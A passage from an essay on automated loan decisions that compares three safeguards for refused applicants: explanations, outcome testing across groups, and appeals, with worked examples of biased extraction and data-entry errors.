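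The evidence is much weaker for text and images, where the useful patterns don't come as a short list of facts. If the loan model's advantage comes from reading employers' letters, the bank would lose that advantage by switching to a points system, which can't read them. As a compromise, the language model could extract facts from the documents and the points system could make the decision. The applicant could then check the entry "two years in current job" against her own papers. The language model might still record facts less favourably for some groups than for others, so someone would have to test the extraction with paired applications. But checking the extraction is a narrower problem than explaining the whole decision.

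### Testing outcomes instead

Other critics think that explanations are the wrong protection. Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation may give people false comfort, because few have the time or expertise to use it. On this view, a regulator should test how the bank treats different groups, require it to keep records and give refused applicants an effective appeal. All three can work even if nobody can say why the model refused a particular person.

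Only outcome tests can reveal some kinds of unfairness. The religious preference that Arcuschin and colleagues detected was a pattern across many paired applications, and no applicant could have found it from her own letter, however faithful it was. Outcome tests also give the bank less room to choose a flattering account, provided someone else designs them. An appeal can correct a bad decision regardless of why the model made it.

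But outcome tests usually miss wrongful refusals, the error that matters most to this applicant, because the bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it approves 8,000 applicants and refuses 2,000, it can compare predictions with repayments only for the 8,000. A model that wrongly refuses hundreds of reliable borrowers could still have an excellent record. The bank can check for this by lending to a random sample of, say, 100 people it would have refused and counting how many repay. This is expensive if the model was right, so banks have little reason to do it unless a supervisor insists.

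Appeals have weaknesses too. According to Mondaq, the toolkit for securities regulators warns that people who oversee AI systems may rely on them too much. An employee who reads the model's fluent paragraph about debt before reviewing the refusal may just agree with the model. The employee should assess the application before seeing the model's answer, and the bank should publish how often appeals succeed.

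The main reply in defence of explanations is that an applicant can't appeal effectively if she doesn't know what to dispute. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union likewise held that people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can properly contest it. Suppose our applicant owes 1,200 but someone at the bank typed 12,000. With the right figure, she would score 32.8 and pass easily. One wrong entry among thousands won't show up in a comparison of groups. A letter telling her that she needed 4,000 more income wouldn't reveal the mistake either, although that would be true of the application the bank assessed. She would find the mistake quickly if the letter listed the data the model used.
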